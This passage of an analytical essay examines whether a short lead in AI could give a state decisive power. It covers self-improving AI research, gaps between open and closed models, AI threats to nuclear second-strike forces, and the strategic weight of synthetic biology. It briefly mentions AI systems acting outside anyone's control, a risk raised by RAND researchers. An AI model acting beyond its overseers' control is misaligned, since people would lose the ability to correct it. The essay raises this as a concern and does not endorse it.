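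A lead in AI could become decisive in at least three ways. AI could speed up AI research, so that the leader keeps pulling further ahead. It could suddenly produce a new weapon that nobody else can counter. Or it could make the leader's economy grow so fast that it outproduces everyone else's. Faster AI research only gives a country better software, so it would have to lead to new weapons or faster growth to change the balance of power.

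### Wonder weapons and systemic shifts

RAND researchers Jim Mitre and Joel Predd distinguish a "wonder weapon" from a "systemic shift" in national power. In his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) gives an example of a wonder weapon: an AI so good at finding weaknesses in computer systems that its owner's first cyberattack would leave the enemy unable to respond with its own. The first country to have such a weapon would gain an immediate advantage.

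In a systemic shift, AI changes what makes armed forces effective. Finding things might become easier than hiding them, or large numbers of cheap weapons might become more useful than a few precise ones. The states that adapt best gain most, and they may not be the ones that made the discovery. Mitre says the history of military innovation supports this, and Britain's early aircraft carriers are an example.

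Mitre and Predd list three other problems: people without expertise could use AGI to make dangerous weapons, AI systems could act outside anyone's control, and the race itself could cause instability. The race could do this even without a real wonder weapon, because a government that believes its rival is about to get one may attack or build up its forces.

### The case that months could decide

Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that if AI begins to improve itself rapidly, it could go from about as capable as people to far more capable in a few months. The country in the lead might not have to rebuild its armed forces before its lead became decisive. Superhuman hacking could shut down an enemy's military, and a fairly small number of drones could threaten all its leaders.

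The leader could then make a temporary lead permanent by stopping its rivals from catching up. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a state with a large enough lead could interfere with its rivals' AI development while it built up an economic, then industrial, and finally military advantage. According to Amadori and colleagues, people who expect a race to have a winner think the winner could end all other AI programmes by threats or war.

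In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half of the AI researchers saw at least a 50% chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But the question was not about war, and faster technological change would not necessarily let one actor dominate.

Aschenbrenner also thinks robot factories could raise economic growth to tens of percent a year. If two economies start at the same size and one grows 30% a year while the other grows 3%, the first will be about ten times larger after ten years. But if the second also reaches 30% after one year, the first stays only about 26% larger. Growth alone is therefore unlikely to turn a short lead into domination. The leader would have to keep its rival from growing as fast for years, perhaps by attacking its AI projects.

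A sudden weapon would avoid this difficulty, but no such weapon exists to test. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* doubts that greater intelligence would make victory easy. An AGI that could simulate a battle accurately might find the way through prepared defences with the fewest losses, but those losses could still be very heavy.

A short lead in AI would most plausibly matter in cyberattacks, because an attacker needs no new factories. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, calls the advantage of moving first in cyber "significant but perishable" in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. AI can help find software flaws before anyone repairs them, but it can also help with the repairs. A short-lived advantage might not let whoever holds it dominate, but it would give them a reason to act before it disappeared.

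### What a six-month lead is worth

*Against racing to AGI* questions whether a slightly better AI would let a country dominate a rival. If AI advances through many levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A lead is then decisive only if it covers enough levels, and how many it covers depends on how fast AI is improving.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, which would be a little over ten times the old pace. The table shows how much progress at the old pace a lead would equal at different speeds.

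| Pace of progress | Value of a six-month lead | Value of a two-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 6 months | 2 months |
| 10 times faster | 5 years | 1 year and 8 months |
| 40 times faster | 20 years | 6 years and 8 months |

A country advancing at ten times the old pace would need a lead of at least two years to match the coalition's 20-to-30-year advantage in the Gulf War. This fits Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of one to three years could be decisive. His claim that a lead of only months could be decisive requires a further assumption, such as progress at forty times the old pace or a sudden jump in an especially useful ability like hacking.

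Copying can turn a six-month lead into a two-month one. Followers can train their models on the answers of the leader's model, a method called distillation. Catching up may also be easier than advancing, because each further improvement in AI tends to take more computing power and data. Theft could erase the lead altogether for a while, and AI companies' security is too weak to rule out theft.

A thief also needs computing power to use the models it steals. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage expects other countries to stay close behind the United States but to have less computing power to adapt and run their models. Suppose the leader advances at ten times the old pace, and a thief steals its newest model but has only enough computing power to advance a quarter as fast. After eight months, the leader is again ahead by five years of progress at the old pace. If the thief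 could steal a new model every two months, the gap would never exceed about 15 months of progress. A computing advantage therefore protects a lead much better against occasional theft than against repeated theft.

### Whether AI research feeds on itself

The argument for a decisive lead is much stronger if better AI makes AI research faster and faster. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when this acceleration would be self-sustaining, meaning that AI could keep speeding up its own progress without more researchers or computing power from outside. Automation alone does not guarantee this, because a company could hand all its research to AI and still slow down as new ideas got harder to find.

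Their basic model has two feedback loops. Better algorithms change how easy it is to find the next improvement, and they also produce more capable AI, which helps with the search. Progress accelerates by itself when

a + (b × c) > 1.

Here, a is the percentage change in the rate of discovery when algorithms become 1% more efficient, leaving out extra help from AI. That extra help is b × c, where b is the percentage change in the rate of discovery when AI becomes 1% more capable, and c is the percentage by which AI becomes more capable when algorithms become 1% more efficient.

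Suppose a is 0.4, b is 0.8 and c is 0.5. Then a + bc is 0.8, so each doubling of efficiency less than doubles the rate of discovery, and percentage growth slows down. If AI became more useful to researchers and b rose to 1.4, the sum would be 1.1 and growth would speed up. If c then fell to 0.2, perhaps because a shortage of data kept better algorithms from producing much better AI, the sum would drop to 0.68. Because b and c are multiplied, a low value of either can stop the acceleration.

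Fast progress does not prove that the condition holds. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms reduced the computing power needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of about 700, or roughly 2.5 each year. But algorithmic progress has so far depended on companies using increasing amounts of computing power, so it might slow down if they ran short of chips, electricity or money.

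Cunningham and colleagues also make a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score. They calculate that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive to sustain an acceleration. Since the launch of coding agents, AI systems that write and test software largely on their own, the actual gain per point seems to have been about 9%. On this estimate, AI was not yet improving research productivity enough to sustain an acceleration in September 2026.

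The margin is not very reassuring, because Cunningham and colleagues find ample evidence that the gain has been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The 9% also depends on engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, which may be wrong. To improve the estimate, Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide their research budgets and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Amodei, who works in the industry, says AI research accelerated sharply in the summer of 2026. If he is right, an average going back to the first coding agents may already be out of date.

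Even a real acceleration might be confined to AI research. An AI could become extremely good at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the results, without becoming much better at running a factory or planning a military campaign. Cunningham and colleagues call the first kind of capability "narrow" and the second "broad". A country whose lead grew only in narrow capabilities could have by far the best AI researchers and still be unable to defeat its rival.

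Acceleration could also help followers along with the leader. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that when organisations share improvements, the field as a whole can become self-amplifying even if no organisation could alone. A leader that closed itself off to protect its advantage might slow its own progress too. In the model, a system can also become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress speed up, which is a reason for caution.

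### How close the followers are

The best-measured gap is between closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, and open-weight models. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier measured the gap at three months and 7 points, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says it had widened slightly since October 2025.

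The true gap may be larger, because developers can tune their models to well-known tests. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost half. If this applied to Epoch's figure, the lag would be nearly eight months. But the post also warns that some private testers may run open models through outside companies that make them perform worse, which would exaggerate the gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

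When progress is fast, a follower only a few months behind can also have much less capable models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another combined index, matching a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then scored 60.

Small differences in ability could also matter for research. If each point on Epoch's index made AI research 9% more productive and these gains compounded, an 8-point advantage would roughly double a research team's productivity, or triple it at the 15% threshold. These figures assume the follower can use only its own models. A follower that could rent the leader's models would be at much less of a disadvantage, unless the leader kept its best ones private. Epoch's comparison covers released models, so it would not show that kind of lead.

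So far, nobody seems to have gained a lead that rivals cannot close. In a pitch to investors quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles." The released models do not yet support this prediction. In August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and other multi-step tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success. But if AI research becomes self-sustaining, the small gaps of 2026 will be a poor guide to the size of later ones.

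### Why power may shift slowly

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country gains most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through its whole economy. His best-known example is the United States, which overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century without leading in every important science. Germany led in much of the new chemical industry, but American manufacturers applied machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries. The United States also trained large numbers of ordinary engineers who could use these methods.

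If AI follows this pattern, the country with the best model in a given month could gain less than one with many competent users of a slightly older model. A paper on international security on OpenAI's website also argues that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic change have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons have. Ding and Allan Dafoe applied this reasoning to armed forces in 2023. According to *Against racing to AGI*, they think AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly, because military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. A country with excellent software still has to build its drones, and robotics has advanced comparatively slowly.

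In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to be as transformative as electricity, but over decades. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products, and from the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Factories gained little at first from replacing a central steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when owners redesigned their buildings and working practices around many smaller motors, which took decades. Hospitals and armies may adopt AI even more slowly, because mistakes there can kill people.

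This is a good argument against assuming that a better model immediately makes a country more powerful, but it is weaker as a forecast of how long the process will take. A capable AI could help a company install and use AI, whereas electric motors could not help redesign a factory. Software also spreads much faster than machinery. Programmers have already adopted AI quickly, and Cloutier and colleagues attribute Anthropic's revenue of more than $65 billion a year largely to coding and similar work. But programmers already work on computers and can often check an AI's output by running it, so other industries may take much longer.

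Slow adoption also does little to prevent a surprise cyberattack. The attacker does not have to wait for factories or hospitals to use AI, and a victim that is slow to update its software is easier to attack. Slow adoption is therefore a strong reason to doubt that AI will quickly produce overwhelming economic power, but a much weaker reason to dismiss the possibility of a wonder weapon.

RAND (2026) divides the competition into five races, including separate ones to develop AGI, use AI for military power and adopt it throughout the economy. It adds that AI accidents and misuse could offset some of the benefits. A country that put AI into its electrical grid and banks quickly but carelessly could have less usable power than a slower rival.

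### What each policy needs to be true

The case for racing for dominance depends on a lead growing large enough to be decisive and lasting despite theft and copying. Cunningham's estimate and the small gaps between released models give no strong reason to expect this yet, although both could change quickly. The winner would also have to keep control of its AI. If power instead shifts slowly as countries adopt AI, a country should probably put less effort into being a few months ahead and more into training people, building infrastructure and using AI well. Kroenig's narrower case for a technological edge can still hold if change is slow.

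The case for one country slowing down alone is stronger if power shifts gradually. A rival that caught up or moved a few months ahead might gain money and influence, but the slower country would have time to respond. If a lead of a few months could be decisive, slowing down alone would be very risky, and a pause would need a reliable agreement. Concern about losing control of AI doesn't depend on a decisive lead, because an uncontrolled system could be dangerous even if no country could use it to dominate the others.

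Deterrence by sabotage makes most sense in a fairly narrow range of cases, where a lead in AI could become decisive over many months and would leave visible signs before it did. If change takes decades, attacking a rival's data centres would create a danger out of proportion to the one its lead poses. If it takes days or weeks, a state may not notice its rival's lead in time to act. Mazarr's alternative, mutual restraint, would need change to take longer than many months.

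War would remain possible even if no lead became decisive. In the earlier example based on Fearon's model, the declining state attacks because its chance of winning would otherwise fall from 50% to 20%, though its rival would still be far from total domination. But when war risks nuclear retaliation, even a shift of that size may not be worth fighting over.

Slow change would also leave more time to build defences first, which Buterin fears could take too long. With only a few months' warning, the leader would have to use its new AI to protect vulnerable systems, including some in rival countries, and so give up part of its advantage.

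## Whether AI could take away a rival's nuclear deterrent

Even a country with a large lead in AI could not safely invade a rival that can destroy its cities. To dominate such a country, it would need either a first strike that left the rival almost nothing to retaliate with or a defence that stopped whatever remained. Specialists disagree about whether AI could provide either. But a government that merely believes it could be disarmed may take dangerous precautions.

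### What a disarming strike requires

Missile silos stay in one place, so an attacker mainly needs accurate warheads. Submarines and mobile missiles, which are carried on large trucks, are much harder to target. The attacker has to find all of them, track them until its weapons arrive, and hit them at almost the same time, because any that escape may fire. It would also want to cut communications between the enemy's leaders and their forces, and shoot down any missiles the enemy still managed to launch.

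Suppose a country has 50 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. Even 95% is hard to achieve, because an attacker would only just reach it with a 98% chance of finding a launcher, a 98% chance of keeping track of it and a 99% chance of hitting it. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 50 is 0.95^50, or about 8%. On average, 2.5 would survive. The table gives the chance of destroying an entire force, again assuming independence.

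| Chance of destroying each target | 4 submarines | 50 mobile launchers | 200 silos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 0.5% | Below 0.01% |
| 95% | 81% | 8% | Below 0.01% |
| 99% | 96% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 95% | 82% |

Missile defence would improve the attacker's odds. If each surviving launcher fired one missile and the defence stopped 90% of them, the chance that no missile got through would rise from 8% to 78%. The attacker would still have a more than one-in-five chance of losing a city.

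But failures may not be independent. If the attacker uses one AI system to find every launcher, a trick that hides one launcher from it may hide the rest too. In an extreme case, there is a 5% chance that a single flaw ruins the whole strike and leaves the full arsenal intact, and a 95% chance that the strike destroys every launcher. Each launcher still has a 95% chance of being destroyed, but the chance that none survives rises from 8% to 95%. Correlated failures can therefore make a strike more tempting. They also make the odds harder to know, because tests against single launchers may not reveal a flaw that would affect all of them.

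### The case for concern

States have traditionally protected their nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them and building many of them. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technology is making hardening and hiding less effective, while arms reductions have left fewer weapons to target. An International Security policy brief based on the article, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. If the United States had fired two warheads at each of 200 silos, about 166 would have survived at the 1985 rate, but only about two at the 2017 rate.

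Hiding has become harder too. In the Gulf War, the coalition struggled greatly to find Iraq's mobile missiles. The United States has since acquired better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can get their data to commanders much faster. Lieber and Press also note that during parts of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. A deterrent that seems secure may therefore already be vulnerable. Snyder and Pelopidas, in *Correspondence* (2019), object that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid basis for doubting the security of American submarines. But the main worry in the policy brief is weaker countries. Lieber and Press expect these countries to struggle to protect their forces, while the most powerful countries succeed in protecting theirs.

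AI could make all those sensors more useful. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how drones could watch mobile launchers continuously while algorithms combined data from many sources almost immediately. Sensors on the seabed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain could warn of passing submarines. The attacker might not need nuclear weapons. Trinkunas and Lin worry that a state might attack nuclear forces with conventional or cyber weapons, hoping its victim would hesitate to retaliate with nuclear ones.

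A cyber "wonder weapon" of the kind Mitre describes might let an attacker disable a rival's nuclear forces without finding them. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers whether superintelligence could produce one.

Cheap manufacturing could be an even bigger problem for the weaker side. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* suggests that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware to a tenth of what it would otherwise be. In the blog post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale writes that the United States now has only 44 interceptors suitable for defence against a nuclear attack, each with a 55% chance of success. If costs fell far enough, pimpale thinks a superpower could afford thousands of interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space. A forum post,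 *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, concludes that nuclear weapons protect a state without comparable AI only temporarily. Such a state might know how to restore its deterrent but be unable to build the weapons fast enough.

### Fearon's answer

James Fearon, whose model of preventive war appears earlier, doubts that AI could undo nuclear deterrence. In his chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a threatened state has many ways to respond, even without advanced AI of its own. It can build decoys, keep bombers in the air and bury spare weapons. It can also make choices at random. If a commander privately flips coins to choose where to send a launcher, no AI can predict the destination, though sensors might still spot the launcher on the way.

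The attacker also cannot rehearse a disarming strike. It gets only one attempt, against an enemy whose full response it has never seen, whereas a country that automates its air traffic control can watch the system work every day and correct its faults. AI could run better simulations, but their results would depend on assumptions that nobody could check, so a leader told that a strike had a 95% chance of success would have little reason to trust the number.

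A missile shield would not stop every nuclear weapon. Fearon suggests that a state facing a near-perfect shield could smuggle small bombs into its rival's territory or release underwater drones near its ports. Russia appears to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly because it feared American missile defences. Such weapons might restore deterrence, but a government would find it hard to keep control of a bomb hidden in a foreign city, and its discovery could start a war.

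Cyberattacks have similar limits. Governments can keep nuclear systems off outside networks and use printed tables of random codes for messages. An attack that still cut communication links might give the attacker only a short time to destroy the weapons themselves, and could even cause the retaliation it was meant to prevent. By most accounts, Perimeter, a Soviet command system, would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. Horowitz notes that experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

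Fearon's argument is strongest for a strike that needs a lot of new hardware. Russia or China would see 100,000 interceptors going into orbit and could start building countermeasures, although either might also attack before the shield was finished. His argument is weaker for a sudden advance in hacking. He accepts that one side might briefly gain a large advantage if it could disable an enemy's conventional command systems while protecting its own, but he doesn't know whether this is realistic.

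### Geist on combining sensor data

A disarming strike depends on sensor fusion, which combines data from many sensors into one picture of where everything is. In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), the RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that more data and faster computers will not reliably produce that picture. Lin (2025) explains Geist's two reasons in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book.

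One problem is that the data may be wrong, either because sensors fail or because the enemy is lying. To decide which reports to ignore, analysts need a theory of how the enemy is trying to deceive them, and they cannot get one from more reports of the same doubtful quality.

Geist's other reason is computational complexity, the way the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger. Suppose sensors detect 100 objects, each of which could be a launcher or a decoy. There are about 10^30 possible combinations, and ten more objects would multiply that number by about a thousand. If the evidence about each object were independent, a computer could judge them one at a time. But whether a convoy is real may depend on whether a radio signal elsewhere is fake, which may in turn depend on other uncertain evidence. In the hardest cases, the launchers could move long before the calculation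 finished.

Lin points out that these results apply only to the hardest cases, and that real battlefields may be easier. A computer can also often find an approximate answer with much less computation. An approximate answer would help greatly in most battles, but one that correctly located 45 of 50 launchers would still leave five to retaliate. Geist's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI can guarantee a perfect strike, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could make hiding much harder.

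Geist also expects AI to help the side that is hiding. Another review of *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, in Insight Turkey, describes what he calls "fog-of-war machines", which would feed an enemy false images and signals, or use physical objects designed to confuse its AI. The defender has an advantage because it knows its own forces and can test its tricks on them. Past predictions also give some reason for doubt. In 1996, the head of the US Air Force said that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find, track and target anything moving on the earth's surface. That period has ended, and in 2026 Horowitz still considers it unclear whether AI will make nuclear forces vulnerable.

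### Submarines and mobile missiles

Although a submarine force offers few targets, an attacker would need a 95% chance of sinking each submarine in the open ocean to have good odds of destroying the whole force, and a single survivor could destroy many cities.

Horowitz doubts that underwater drones will soon be able to follow a submarine and report its position in real time, because they are small, short of power and hard to communicate with underwater. Even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known narrow waters, would be hard for drones to monitor without better batteries and electronics. Fearon reports a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could, if necessary, keep missile submarines in large lakes, where enemy navies could not reach them. A country with several quiet submarines at sea should therefore be among the last to lose its deterrent. A country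 that keeps only one on patrol is more exposed, since a single detection might be enough to take its deterrent away.

Mobile missiles are more vulnerable, especially before they leave their bases. According to Pimpale, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, so they would be parked if an attack came without warning. Once the launchers disperse, the attacker has to know where they will be when its weapons arrive. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel about nine kilometres during a warhead's 14-minute flight, so it could be anywhere in an area of up to 270 square kilometres, though roads would narrow the search. The attacker would have to redirect its weapons in flight or bombard the whole area.

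Decoys would make the task even harder. If the country with 50 launchers added 200 convincing decoys, an attacker using two warheads per target would need 500 warheads instead of 100. But a small, poor state may not be able to build or move that many decoys, and could have trouble feeding and guarding crews scattered across the country. It also has to disperse its launchers before an attack, and its rival may mistake this for preparation to attack.

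AI therefore seems more likely to weaken the deterrents of small nuclear states than those of the United States, Russia or China. But even a small state may remain safe from invasion, because its rival would have to risk losing cities to gain something it could live without. Fearon thinks, for example, that nuclear weapons make North Korea quite secure against invasion, even though its economy is tiny and its population is about 7% of America's.

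### If leaders fear they could be disarmed

A government does not know exactly what its rival's AI can do, so it may act on fear. Trinkunas and Lin expect that a state worried about its nuclear forces might launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before any warhead arrives. It might also let commanders in the field decide to use nuclear weapons, so that an attack on the capital could not prevent retaliation. Both measures make a disarming strike less likely to work but an accidental war more likely.

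In the Texas National Security Review's spring 2026 issue, Horowitz argues that states with less confidence in their second strike will take more risks with AI in their nuclear forces. He thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan may be tempted to automate, while the United States can be cautious. Autocrats may also want to automate so that they rely less on people who might refuse an order or join a coup. Horowitz presents this as a theory. Armed forces have only begun to use modern AI in this area, so there is little evidence to test it.

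Automation could remove the kind of human judgement that mattered in the Soviet false alarm of 1983. A warning system reported incoming American missiles, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was malfunctioning and reported a fault instead of an attack. Even a small loss of such scepticism could matter a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. If a country launches on warning, its system produces one convincing false alarm a year and people reject 99% of them, it has about a 26% chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake within 30 years. If people trusted the system more and rejected only 95%, the chance would be about 79%.

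Experiments that Horowitz cites suggest that people trust machines too much. People monitoring a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid. They missed problems the aid had not flagged and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. AI for detecting nuclear attacks would also have to learn from simulations, because there are so few real cases.

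Horowitz expects overconfidence to be most dangerous when a technology is new. Once people have learned from experience how far to trust AI, it could make false alarms less dangerous, because faster detection would give leaders more time to think. He also notes that armed forces have strong reasons to test their systems and keep control of their weapons. Those reasons may matter less to a government that expects to lose everything in the first ten minutes of a war.

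### The understanding on human control

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. Horowitz takes this as evidence that even rivals can cooperate to avoid a war that neither wants. Britain and France have made similar commitments, but he does not list Russia among the states that have.

The understanding does not stop either country from using AI to track the other's submarines, analyse warnings or advise its leaders. A president who ordered a launch because an AI wrongly reported an attack would still control the decision. The two presidents set up no inspections, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of a command system is automatic. Horowitz warns that the states with the least secure forces are the most likely to automate but may be the least willing to accept a similar rule.

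He also suggests an agreement on accidents involving autonomous military systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Governments would share information about these systems so that rivals are less likely to mistake a malfunction for an attack. This would help mostly in peacetime, because in a crisis a rival may not believe that a malfunction was an accident.

### Racing and pausing under each outcome

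If nuclear deterrence holds, a country that wins the race to AGI still cannot conquer or freely coerce a major nuclear power. In that case, Fearon sees much less reason for an all-out race or for attacks on a rival's AI projects. Economic growth would not change this, since a richer country is just as vulnerable to a warhead. An 80,000 Hours interview with Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani makes a similar point about Russia, which is far weaker than the United States but can raise the risk of nuclear war over anything it cares about enough.

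Secure deterrence also makes a pause less risky, because a rival that cheated could not dominate, though it could gain a great deal. A lead in AI would still matter. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China attack American forces early in a war over Taiwan, so Kroenig's argument for keeping a military edge would still apply. Secure deterrence also would not help keep AI under control.

If AI does threaten deterrence, a country gains far more by leading in AI, but trying to lead is also far more dangerous. In the earlier bargaining example, losses of 50 on each side made preventive war pointless over a prize of 100. If the leader's expected losses fell to 10 while its rival's stayed at 50, a shift of more than 60 percentage points in the chance of winning would again be enough to cause a war. Slowing down alone would also be very dangerous, since the country that did so might lose its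 own deterrent.

An agreed pause would be most valuable in that situation, but also hardest to trust, because a country that cheated successfully could disarm everyone else. If countries could use existing models to build sensors and interceptors, the agreement would have to limit those as well as AI training. Lieber and Press add that cutting nuclear arsenals could make matters worse by leaving an attacker fewer targets. States could also make their own forces harder to find and destroy, which would be useful whether or not AI threatens them. A rival would have little to fear from better-hidden submarines or more reliable command links, provided they did not also make a first strike easier.

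## What synthetic biology does to the balance of power

Synthetic biology is the design of new or altered organisms, usually by writing or editing their DNA. Biologists have moved genes between species since the 1970s, but cheaper tools have brought it closer to ordinary engineering. Sequencing a human genome cost hundreds of millions of dollars in the early 2000s and now costs less than $1,000, according to *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), a report by the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress set up to advise it. Machines that print DNA to order cost only tens of thousands of dollars, and AI can predict the shape of most proteins, which helps researchers design new ones. Living cells remain hard to engineer because most proteins do several jobs and the same DNA has different effects in different cell types.

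Synthetic biology could change the balance of power in three ways. A country with a strong biotechnology industry could grow richer and make others depend on its medicines and materials. A government could secretly build biological weapons that are more dangerous or harder to trace. Cheaper tools could also let small groups do damage that once only a state could do. Rivals have time to respond to industrial strength because it builds up over many years, but a weapon could appear without warning.

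### The American case for speed

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) argues that the United States must act within three years or risk losing its lead to China for good. China made biotechnology a national priority about 20 years ago. Chinese companies launched 3% of the world's new drug trials in 2013 and 28% in 2023. Between 2010 and 2023, American researchers' share of the most cited papers on synthetic biology fell from 45% to 7%, while Chinese researchers' share rose from 13% to 60%.

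The Commission worries a great deal about dependence on China. It imagines a Chinese company discovering a cure for cancer and Beijing cutting off the supply during a crisis over Taiwan, until Americans demand that their president abandon the island. In a 2024 survey, 79% of American drug companies already relied on Chinese contractors for some of their manufacturing. Mondaq's *Biotechnology And National Security* reports that China also controls the raw or starting materials for 94% of the world's amoxicillin, a common antibiotic. A threat to withhold medicines could weaken the United States in a conventional conflict without endangering any nuclear missiles.

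These figures are good evidence that China has advanced quickly, but much weaker evidence for the Commission's claim that if China reaches the great breakthrough first, the United States "will never catch up". China itself came from far behind, and the Commission notes that the United States lagged in military aviation before the First World War and later dominated it. Both cases suggest that a country can recover from a late start. Stockpiles and alternative suppliers would also reduce the dependence on Chinese drugs, although new factories take years to build.

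NSCEB sums up its strategy as "make America innovate faster, and slow China down." To speed up American innovation, it wants at least $15 billion over five years, a coordinating office in the White House, a government-backed investment fund, simpler regulation and a network of plants where companies can learn to produce at scale. To slow China down, it wants to restrict Chinese suppliers, American investment in Chinese biotechnology and Chinese access to American biological data.

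By the Commission's own count in *Shaping the Future of Biotechnology* (2026), 21 provisions reflecting its recommendations had become law by January 2026. The best known is the BIOSECURE Act, which President Trump signed in December 2025. It bars federal agencies from contracting with companies that use equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern" on the contracted work, according to Baker McKenzie's *The BIOSECURE Act becomes law* (2026). The government must publish its first list of those companies by 18 December 2026, according to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026). In October the Treasury also proposed banning certain American investments in Chinese biotechnology.

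Washington has found it harder to speed up its own industry. In June 2026 the Commission's chair, Senator Todd Young, admitted that some of its boldest ideas, including simpler regulation and new manufacturing plants, had not yet been carried out, as IANS's *China outpacing US in biotech race* reports. None of the three plants announced under an existing programme was operating. After the Commission finished its report, the Trump administration also froze billions of dollars of biomedical research funding at leading universities, according to BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns*. Multinationals, meanwhile, were strengthening their ties with Chinese biotechnology firms, signing more than 150 licensing deals with them in 2025, worth over $135 billion, according to the Commission's vice chair in MassBio's *CEO Innovation Policy Update 08.06.26* (2026).

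A race to make medicines is fairly safe for strategic stability, because the gains come slowly and a Chinese cancer drug helps American patients as long as China keeps selling it. But the Commission also wants the United States to have "superior and overwhelming capabilities" in biotechnology for defence, while keeping its ban on biological weapons. Rivals cannot easily check that the ban is being kept, because a laboratory that develops vaccines against dangerous pathogens has many of the same skills and equipment as one that makes weapons. Each side's defences can therefore look like preparations for an attack.

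### Why biological weapons deter poorly

A nuclear arsenal deters because everyone knows it exists and roughly what it would do. A state cannot show off a biological arsenal in the same way without revealing that it has broken the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, and helping its rivals prepare a defence. A contagious disease may also spread back to the country that released it.

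When President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, he described their consequences as "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable". He also thought they had little value on the battlefield and were unreliable as deterrents. His motives were not purely humanitarian, and Biberman's *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* recounts that he hoped the decision would make it easier to defend the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

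Biological attacks are also hard to deter. Biberman, a political scientist, gives three reasons. Engineered weapons could take countless forms, so nobody can prepare for them all. Victims might not notice an attack until long afterward. Even then, they might not know who was responsible. She thinks new techniques are removing the practical problems that once made states reluctant to use such weapons. For example, if a government could protect its own people beforehand, it would have less to fear from the disease it released.

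Uncertain attribution matters because a threat deters an attacker only if the expected harm from retaliation exceeds the gain from the attack. If an attack would bring a government 20 units of benefit and retaliation would do it 100 units of harm, the threat works only when the chance of retaliation is above 20%. If retaliation would do 10,000 units of harm, a chance just over 0.2% is enough. A nuclear threat can therefore deter even an attacker that expects to remain unidentified, as long as it believes the victim might retaliate on imperfect evidence.

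American governments have deliberately kept this possibility open. In the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, a formal statement of policy, the Obama administration promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that kept their non-proliferation commitments, but reserved the right to change that promise if biological weapons became more threatening. Chyba points out that the first Trump administration's Review also linked nuclear policy to "highly lethal biological weapons". In 2022 the Biden administration again declined to say that American nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack, because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic damage.

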